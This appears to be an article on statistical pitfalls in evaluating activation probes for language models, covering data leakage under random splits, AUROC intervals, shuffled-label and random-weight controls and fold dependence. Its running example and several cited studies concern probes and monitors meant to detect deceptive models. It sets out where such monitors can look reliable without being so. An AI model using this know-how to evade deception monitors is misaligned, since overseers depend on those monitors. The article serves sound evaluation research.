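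The number of inputs may affect how much scores change with the split. The reasoning study's probes, which included a small neural network, had 128 inputs, and their scores also changed little. But the arithmetic probes used full activations and their scores were just as stable, so a large number of inputs doesn't always make scores depend on the split. A direct test would compress the ScientistQA activations to different sizes and compare the two splits at each size, using the same classifier throughout.

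**The strength of the real signal.** A leak has less room to raise a score that is already close to 1. Suppose the probe scores of both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means are D apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

with Φ as before. A leak that increases D by 0.8 raises an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79, but an AUROC of 0.99 only to 0.998.

The ceiling doesn't explain the difference between the two methods, because the difference remains when the ScientistQA results are converted to this scale. The random split increased D by 0.75 to 0.91 for the hidden-state classifier in all six comparisons, and by 0.08 to 0.23 for the perturbation method. The hidden-state classifier leaked much more even where the two methods had similar grouped scores.

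In the arithmetic study, by contrast, an increase of 0.8 in D would have raised the AUROCs by only 0.002 to 0.007. The scores varied by about that much between folds, so their stability is weak evidence that nothing leaked. The reasoning study is more informative because an accuracy of 75% is low enough for a leak to raise it noticeably. In the dishonesty study, the real trace of fine-tuning and the leak could each produce a score near 1.0, and the published AUROCs aren't enough to determine how much the leak contributed.

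No study varied group size, label pattern or signal strength while keeping everything else the same. None reports shuffling labels between whole groups under a random split, the test described earlier. Zolfaghari shuffled labels and got AUROCs of 0.495 to 0.500. If the labels were shuffled row by row, as is common, this also broke the link between groups and labels, so the test would have missed this kind of leak.

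### New scenarios and new datasets

Under a grouped split, the training and test scenarios still share authors, instructions, templates and a labelling method, so a probe can use any pattern in these that correlates with the label. Those patterns may not hold in a new dataset, where the topics and style of the texts usually differ too.

The researchers in the reasoning study found that their first labels partly reflected which type of error they had inserted, because the keyword rule that assigned the labels sometimes counted words in an inserted error as the model's own correction. The same kind of probe on the same activations had a three-way accuracy of 99.9% with these labels and 75.0% with labels assigned by a language model. Grouping by question couldn't have exposed the problem, because the same types of inserted error appeared in every fold.

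In the dishonesty study, all honest rows come from one copy of a model and all dishonest rows from another. Grouping by question leaves both copies on both sides of the split, so the probe may simply learn which copy is running. The results on other texts are hard to explain otherwise. Zolfaghari trained probes on TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on exam questions from MMLU. The AUROC was above 0.99 for four of the five models and 0.91 for Pythia-1.4B, the smallest. On reworded TruthfulQA questions, which should have been easier, it was only 0.52 to 0.59 for all five models.

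The probes also worked on MMLU, whose wording is entirely different, which is evidence against Zolfaghari's conclusion that they depend on the wording of the questions. The fine-tuned copies used for the reworded questions may have had different training settings, because the original computing environment was lost. A probe that mainly detected features of the original copies would do well on MMLU and fail on retrained copies. Training the probe on one pair of copies and testing it on a pair fine-tuned separately would check this.

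Other deception probes have also had mixed results on new data. Zolfaghari cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes trained on simple contrasts between honesty and dishonesty transferred well to some new deception settings. In *Liars' Bench*, a test collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, such probes sometimes performed close to chance on other kinds of lie.

ScientistQA allows a comparison of all three levels. Tong and colleagues trained classifiers on questions about scientists and tested them, without any adjustment, on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The table gives AUROCs for Llama, with ranges where the paper has more than one version of the result:

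| Test questions | Hidden-state classifier | Perturbation method |
|---|---|---|
| new questions, with people shared between training and test data | 0.904 | 0.917 |
| new people | 0.730–0.765 | 0.908–0.910 |
| new domains | 0.677–0.753 | 0.931 |

For the hidden-state classifier, the score on the grouped split was a much better guide to performance in new domains than the score on the random split. The perturbation method did better in new domains. Tong and colleagues suspect this is because the new questions concern prominent people and buildings that the model knows well. A new dataset can be easier than the old one, so a good score on it doesn't necessarily mean the probe has learned something general.

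Yen shows that a grouped score can also be a poor predictor of which layer will work on another task. In the new task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was told to split biographies, each with one wrong year, into single claims and correct any mistakes. The probe had to distinguish the 108 claims that gave the true year from the 62 that repeated the wrong one. On held-out NQ-Swap examples, the probe's accuracy was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. On the biographies, its AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28.

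Even 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because at layer 28, 95% of randomly drawn directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same claims. After correction for the 21 layers tested, only layer 28 beat random directions, and only under two of the three ways of drawing them. Yen also trained probes directly on the claims, with folds grouped by person, and they scored 0.98 to 1.00. But they also reached 1.00 when the task was only to tell which version of a biography a claim came from. A near-perfect grouped score on such a small contrast may therefore have little to do with the concept under study, as with the web-agent probe that scored 0.998 but couldn't tell malicious banners from scrambled ones.

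Researchers can test part of this gap without a new dataset by holding out whole kinds of scenario. Goel and colleagues trained their probes on four types of arithmetic error and tested them on the fifth. The AUROC was above 0.91 for every combination of model and held-out error type, which suggests that the probes don't just recognise one kind of wrong number. All the problems came from the same 12 templates, so the result doesn't extend to mistakes in, for example, a legal argument. The same probes couldn't predict whether a wrong step would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53.

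*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses a stricter version of this approach, holding out one of eight scenario types at a time. The study uses probes to test whether a model represents, for instance, that a person acted intentionally. The researchers built short stories from 11 templates and put every story of the held-out type in the test set, even when the relationship between the characters differed. A probe can't pass this test by memorizing the setting of a particular type, though it could still rely on writing patterns shared by all 11 templates.

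For the random folds, the researchers used stories adapted from real Reddit posts. Because the stories differ as well as the split, comparing the two sets of scores wouldn't isolate the effect of the split. The researchers also asked the model about both responsibility and blame in each Reddit story, so one story can supply two rows with the same intention label. If random folds separate those rows, the probe can predict the label by matching the story. Keeping both rows in the same fold would prevent this.

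## What small labelled datasets can and cannot show

Suppose the researchers in the running example train their probe with grouped folds, average the 250 token scores in each reply, and get an AUROC of 0.80 over the 40 scenarios. The probe almost certainly beats guessing, but its true AUROC could be from about 0.66 to 0.94. If they counted tokens instead of scenarios, they would report a range of 0.79 to 0.81.

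### The standard error of an AUROC

Both ranges come from an approximation that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982. For an AUROC of A from n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases,

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is the chance that two random positive cases both outrank one random negative case, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is the chance that one random positive case outranks two random negative ones. For an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The results for three AUROCs are:

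| AUROC | Standard error, 20 scenarios per class | 95% interval | Standard error, 5,000 tokens per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 0.071 | 0.66 to 0.94 | 0.004 |
| 0.95 | 0.036 | 0.88 to 1.02 | 0.002 |

The interval for 0.95 extends past 1, which is impossible. Computing it on the log-odds scale and converting back gives 0.81 to 0.99.

With 20 scenarios per class, the AUROC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard error of 0.092, so an AUROC has to reach about 0.68 to be significant at the 5% level. An AUROC of 0.80 has a p-value of about 0.001. Forty scenarios are therefore enough to show that a good probe beats chance, but too few to tell whether its AUROC is 0.70 or 0.90.

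If the 0.80 is a pooled AUROC over all tokens, neither standard error is right. With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.1, the design effect is 25.9, so the standard error is about five times the naive one, or roughly 0.02.

### Why a perfect training fit means nothing

Three points in a plane, not all on one line, can have any combination of two labels, and a straight line will still separate the labels. With four points, a line can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings. Thomas Cover worked out the general rule in 1965. For N points in d dimensions, with no special alignment among them, the number of labellings that a linear classifier can fit perfectly is

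2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. If N is at most d + 1, this equals 2^N, which is every possible labelling. If N is 2(d + 1), it is exactly half of them.

The running example has 40 scenario averages in 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe can fit every one of the about 1.1 trillion ways to label those 40 scenarios without an error. With 8,194 scenarios, it could still fit half of the possible labellings.

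This problem remains when the probe is trained on the 10,000 token rows. A linear probe could almost never fit 10,000 independently labelled rows in 4,096 dimensions, but all the tokens of a scenario have the same label, so the probe only has to separate 40 groups. Under the assumptions used earlier to calculate leakage, with equal variance in all dimensions and an ICC of 0.1, there is a direction along which every scenario offset scores exactly +1 or −1 to match its label, however the labels are assigned. Token noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 along that direction, so about four of the 10,000 tokens land on the wrong side, and the probe has thousands of other dimensions with which to correct them.

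A perfect fit also leaves the direction undetermined. The differences between 40 scenario averages span only 39 dimensions, and changing the probe in any of the other 4,057 has no effect on how it ranks those averages. *From Behavior to Mechanism* describes two methods that scored about equally well but found directions of very different reliability. The study divided 100 prompts into halves, computed a direction from each half, and tested it on the other. Directions from differences of class means had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.96, and those from a regularised regression had 0.96 and 0.91. The two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, but the two regression directions had a similarity of only 0.29. Fifty prompts were enough to find a direction that predicts well, but the regression's direction depended heavily on which prompts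 were used.

### Shuffled labels and untrained models

The same study shows what a permutation test can establish in this situation. It examined why Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 42 of the 100 prompts with a clarifying question or something similar, and the other 58 more directly. The probe used one activation of 8,192 numbers per prompt, taken just before the response began, so each row of data was a different prompt. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 0.63 at the first layer and peaked at 0.866 in later layers.

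From layer 16 onwards, accuracy with the real labels was higher than in all 200 runs with shuffled labels at the same layer, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

A p-value of 0.005 is the smallest that 200 shuffles can produce. The study tested 20 layers, and multiplying 0.005 by 20 gives about 0.10, so no single layer would pass the simplest correction for multiple tests. More shuffles would remove this limit. The finding is hardly in doubt, because 16 of the 20 layers beat every shuffle, although neighbouring layers don't provide independent evidence.

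If a probe scores higher than probes trained on shuffled labels, the activations contain information about the label, but that information may come straight from the text. The study therefore trained the same kind of probe on the activations of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had not written any of the responses. This probe reached 0.72, probably because some prompts are visibly more ambiguous than others. The gap of about 0.14 between the two models' probes is a better measure of what the large model adds than the comparison with shuffled labels. If the errors of the two probes were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.06, so it is probably real but could be much smaller than 0.14.

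Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, use a stricter comparison. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for multiple tests. Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. In cross-validation, a simple probe still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive.

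This needn't be a statistical accident. A network with random weights scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so activations for sentences containing "awful" still differ from those for sentences containing "wonderful". Shuffling the labels would correctly show that the activations carry information about sentiment, but not that BERT had learned anything about sentiment in training.

Méloux and colleagues compared trained BERT with 20 randomly initialised copies, using 1,000 sentences. On sentiment, every layer of the trained model scored well above chance, but none differed significantly from the random copies. On parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers differed significantly. But with 20 random copies, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, and a single random copy that matches the trained model raises it to 0.095. The sentiment result is therefore weak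 evidence that training added nothing, especially since the trained model's advantage over the random copies grew in later layers.

These controls answer different questions:

| Control | What a clearly higher score shows |
|---|---|
| labels shuffled between scenarios | the activations contain information about the label |
| same model with random weights | training made that information easier to read |
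| smaller trained model | the larger model represents more than the smaller one does |

A few dozen prompts can also provide strong evidence when each prompt serves as its own control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed the difference-of-means direction from the model's activations while it responded to 50 test prompts. Clarifying responses fell from 21 to 9, with 14 prompts no longer getting one and 2 newly getting one (p = 0.004). With the two halves of the dataset exchanged, they fell from 23 to 5, and no prompt newly got one (p = 0.000008). Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 clarifying responses in the two tests. Because the effect was large and each prompt was compared with itself, the differences between prompts that widen the confidence interval of an AUROC mattered much less.

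### Significance tests with few scenarios

As the earlier example with six scenarios showed, uncorrected clustered standard errors and a normal distribution make p-values too small when there are few clusters. The table shows the size of the problem for a comparison of two class means, assuming normally distributed scenario means and replies of equal length:

| Scenarios per class | Critical t-value (normal: 1.96) | False positives at a nominal 5%, without corrections | Smallest two-sided permutation p-value |
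|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 18% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 12% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 8% | 0.00001 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 6% | practically 0 |

The last column gives the smallest possible p-value, which is 2 divided by the number of ways to assign the labels, for example 2/252 for five scenarios against five. Five scenarios per class can give a significant result, but not after a simple correction for testing ten layers, which raises the minimum to 0.08. With matched pairs, the minimum is 2 divided by the number of sign patterns, so researchers need at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

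Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, compare several ways to correct clustered standard errors. Economists call the common ones CV₁, CV₂ and CV₃. CV₁ multiplies the variance by a constant slightly above 1. CV₂ enlarges each cluster's errors to make up for the cluster's own influence on the fitted values. CV₃, also known as the jackknife, measures each cluster's errors against a regression fitted without that cluster. Applied to the example with six scenarios, they give:

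| Method | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, normal distribution | 0.133 | 0.024 |
| CV₁ | 0.149 | 0.10 |
| CV₂ | 0.163 | 0.13 |
| CV₃ | 0.183 | 0.16 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | – | 0.125 |

The three corrected p-values use a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of scenarios, which is standard practice.

The wild cluster bootstrap changes the signs of the scenarios' errors instead of resampling the scenarios. Researchers first fit the data as if the classes had the same mean, which is 0.45 in the example. They then flip a coin for each scenario, reverse the sign of all its deviations from 0.45 if the coin shows tails, and recompute the t-statistic. Six scenarios have 64 possible sign patterns, and eight give a statistic at least as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is 8/64. Pesaran and Xie cite earlier work showing that with 12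 or fewer clusters, it's better to multiply each cluster's deviations by a number drawn from six values than from just +1 and −1.

Pesaran and Xie also propose their own correction. In their simulations, it generally did better than the conventional and jackknife standard errors and about as well as the wild bootstrap, but no method was best in every setting. Their mathematical result is probably more useful for planning a study. When a label applies to whole clusters, the relative bias of the usual estimators depends on the number of clusters in the smaller class. With 5 deceptive and 500 honest scenarios, the uncorrected standard error is about 10% too small, almost the same as with 5 of each. Adding honest scenarios is often easy, but it barely reduces this bias when there are few deceptive ones.

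### Intervals for small test sets

Accuracy, detection rates and false-alarm rates are proportions, and the standard interval for a proportion is often wrong in small samples. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) consider this interval adequate for benchmarks with thousands of examples but argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred, where it usually makes error bars much too small. They found in tests that ordinary bootstrap intervals also performed poorly, and they recommend Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods designed for small samples instead.

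A Bayesian interval combines the results with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the data came in. The simplest prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If a probe then classifies 18 of 20 scenarios correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 0.70 to 0.97, compared with 0.77 to 1.03 from the standard formula.

The difference matters most when there are no errors. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 20 honest scenarios, the standard interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Bayesian interval has an upper limit of 16%, so the monitor might still wrongly flag one honest conversation in seven. Treating the 5,000 honest tokens as independent would lower that limit to 0.07%.

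Anglin measured how far the standard interval falls short. For a true detection rate of 95% and 20 relevant cases, it contained the true rate only about 66% of the time, and so did the ordinary bootstrap interval. When several texts come from one person, Anglin replaces the number of texts with the effective sample size and then multiplies that by

(1.96 / critical t-value)²

where the t-value has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of people. The factor is 0.94 for 40 people but only 0.50 for five, because the data say little about how much people vary. Standard small-sample intervals with both adjustments had close to 95% coverage in simulations with 5 to 50 people.

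### Why folds are not independent experiments

The five AUROCs from five-fold cross-validation come from overlapping data, so they can't be treated as results from five separate experiments when computing a standard error. In the running example, any two of the five training sets share 24 of their 32 scenarios, and each test fold is part of the training data in the other four rounds.

If each fold's score has variance v and any two have correlation c, the average over K folds has the variance

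v × [1/K + (1 − 1/K) × c]

This is the design effect again, with the whole dataset as a single cluster. We can't estimate the correlation c from the spread between folds, because the average spread is v(1 − c), where v is the variance. A small variance with no correlation gives the same average spread as a larger variance with some correlation. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio pointed out this problem in 2003, and Bengio and Yves Grandvalet showed in 2004 that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for all distributions.

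Researchers in other fields mostly ignore the dependence between folds. In their May 2026 preprint, *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues examined 210 studies that compared models across folds and described their statistical test clearly enough to check. Of these, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent folds. All 210 had appeared in high-impact journals, and the mistake was about equally common whether or not a journal had strict policies on statistics and data sharing.

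Zeng and colleagues made two copies of a dataset and randomly scrambled the same share of labels in each, so models trained on the two copies had the same expected performance. A paired t-test on the scores from ten folds should have found a difference 5% of the time, but it found one about 19% of the time, averaged over 420 simulated settings. When they repeated the cross-validation 30 times with new folds and used all 300 scores in the test, the rate was 77%.

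The variance formula comes close to both numbers. With c = 0.1, it predicts false-positive rates of 15% for one round of ten folds and 74% for 30 rounds. Adding rounds shrinks the naive standard error towards zero, but the true variance never falls below c × v, so the false-positive rate approaches 100%. Zeng and colleagues emphasise that an invalid test doesn't make the estimate itself wrong.

The most common remedy, from Nadeau and Bengio, assumes that c equals the share of data in each test fold. For J scores with a sample variance of S², the corrected standard error is

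√[S² × (1/J + test size/training size)]

Suppose a new probe's AUROC is higher than the old one's by 0.125, 0.0625, 0.0625, 0 and 0.0625 in the five folds. The average difference is 0.0625, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.034. The correction replaces 1/5 with 1/5 + 8/32, which makes the standard error 1.5 times as large and raises the p-value to 0.10.

The assumption about c may be wrong, and in one set of simulations the corrected test still gave somewhat too many false positives. Zeng and colleagues therefore propose splitting the data into random halves, running cross-validation separately in each, and repeating this with new halves. The two results from one split share no data, so researchers can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it. This worked well in their simulations, but it leaves less data for training, which is a problem for a small study. In the running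 example, each probe would train on 16 scenarios instead of 32. Zeng and colleagues suggest the corrected t-test as an alternative when data are scarce.

A permutation test avoids the problem if researchers rerun the whole cross-validation for each shuffle of the labels, because the shuffled results then have the same overlap between folds as the real result. However, it tests only whether a probe beats chance, not whether one probe is better than another.

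### Planning a labelling budget

With J scenarios of m tokens each, the variance of a mean score is proportional to [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]/J, where ρ is the ICC. At an ICC of 0.1, this gives the following standard errors, in standard deviations of the token scores:

| Scenarios | Tokens per scenario | Rows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.069 |
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 0.051 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 0.049 |
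| 80 | 250 | 20,000 | 0.036 |

Going from 10 to 250 tokens per scenario cuts the variance by 45%, while doubling the number of scenarios cuts it by 50%. Eighty scenarios with 10 tokens each therefore give slightly lower variance than 40 scenarios with 250 tokens each, with less than a tenth of the rows.

When one label covers a whole reply, the extra tokens cost almost nothing, so researchers should save all of them and spend their budget on scenarios. The decision is harder when people have to label individual phrases. If a new scenario costs a and each label within it costs b, the best number of labels per scenario is

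√[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose writing a scenario takes 30 minutes, labelling a phrase takes one minute, and the researchers have 40 hours. At an ICC of 0.1, the formula gives about 16 labels per scenario:

| Labels per scenario | Scenarios in 40 hours | Total labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 77 | 0.114 |
| 16 | 52 | 832 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 18 | 1,800 | 0.078 |
| 250 | 8 | 2,000 | 0.114 |

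The 2,000 labels from eight scenarios provide no more information than 77 labels from 77 scenarios. Anglin gives a similar example for a classifier with 90% accuracy and an ICC of 0.1. With 400 labelled texts, the 95% interval is ±0.043 if each person contributes 10 texts and ±0.093 if each contributes 50. Part of that increase comes from the t-distribution, which gives a wider interval when there are fewer people, here eight instead of 40.

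Researchers can use the Hanley–McNeil formula to calculate how many scenarios they need to estimate an AUROC with a given precision. If they expect an AUROC of 0.80, they need 39 scenarios per class for a confidence interval of ±0.10 and 151 per class for ±0.05.

Researchers can still use all the tokens to train a probe. Fitting a probe doesn't require the tokens to be independent, and more tokens per scenario give a better estimate of each scenario's average activation. Training on tokens also makes sense if the monitor will score tokens one at a time. Independence matters when researchers compute an error bar or p-value. They can then use 20 scenarios per class as the sample size, even if they trained the probe on 8,000 tokens.

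Researchers who train a probe on individual tokens should ignore the standard errors that regression software prints, because those usually assume independent rows. They also need to choose the regularisation strength again if they change the number of tokens. Scikit-learn's logistic regression adds the penalty to the sum of the errors over all rows, so with 250 rows per scenario instead of one, the same setting regularises about 250 times less strongly.

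### A worked report

For the running example, a report of the main result could look like this. The scores are invented, and the interval uses the Hanley–McNeil formula:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe separates new deceptive scenarios from new honest ones of the kind this team writes, for this language model |
| Counts | 1 model, no templates, 40 scenarios (20 deceptive, 20 honest), 1 wording and 1 generation each, 250 tokens per generation, 10,000 rows |
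| Unit of inference | Scenario |
| Split | Five folds of 4 deceptive and 4 honest scenarios, with all rows of a scenario in one fold; 20 different assignments of scenarios to folds |
| Choices | Layer (out of 10) and regularisation strength (out of 5), both chosen in inner grouped folds |
| Score | AUROC within each test fold, using the mean token score of each scenario, averaged over folds and assignments: 0.80 |
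| Interval | 0.66 to 0.94, based on 20 scenarios per class; leaves out variation from retraining the probe |
| Null distribution | 200 shuffles of labels between scenarios, with the full procedure rerun each time: mean 0.50, standard deviation 0.10, maximum 0.76; p = 1/201 = 0.005 |
| Untrained model | Same procedure on a copy with random weights: 0.61; difference 0.19, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.40 from a bootstrap over scenarios |

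The last two rows support different conclusions. The probe clearly does better than the shuffled-label baseline, so the activations contain information about deception or something that goes with it in these scenarios. But the interval for the difference from the untrained model includes zero, so 40 scenarios are too few to rule out that the probe mostly picks up on the words in the replies.

The shuffles take the most computation. One assignment of folds requires 1,005 probes, so running 20 assignments for each of 200 shuffles would require about four million. Averaging each scenario's token activations before training would reduce every fit from thousands of rows to at most 32, which would make this manageable on an ordinary computer. The researchers could also publish the 40 scenario scores from each assignment, so that readers could recompute the AUROC and its interval without the activations.
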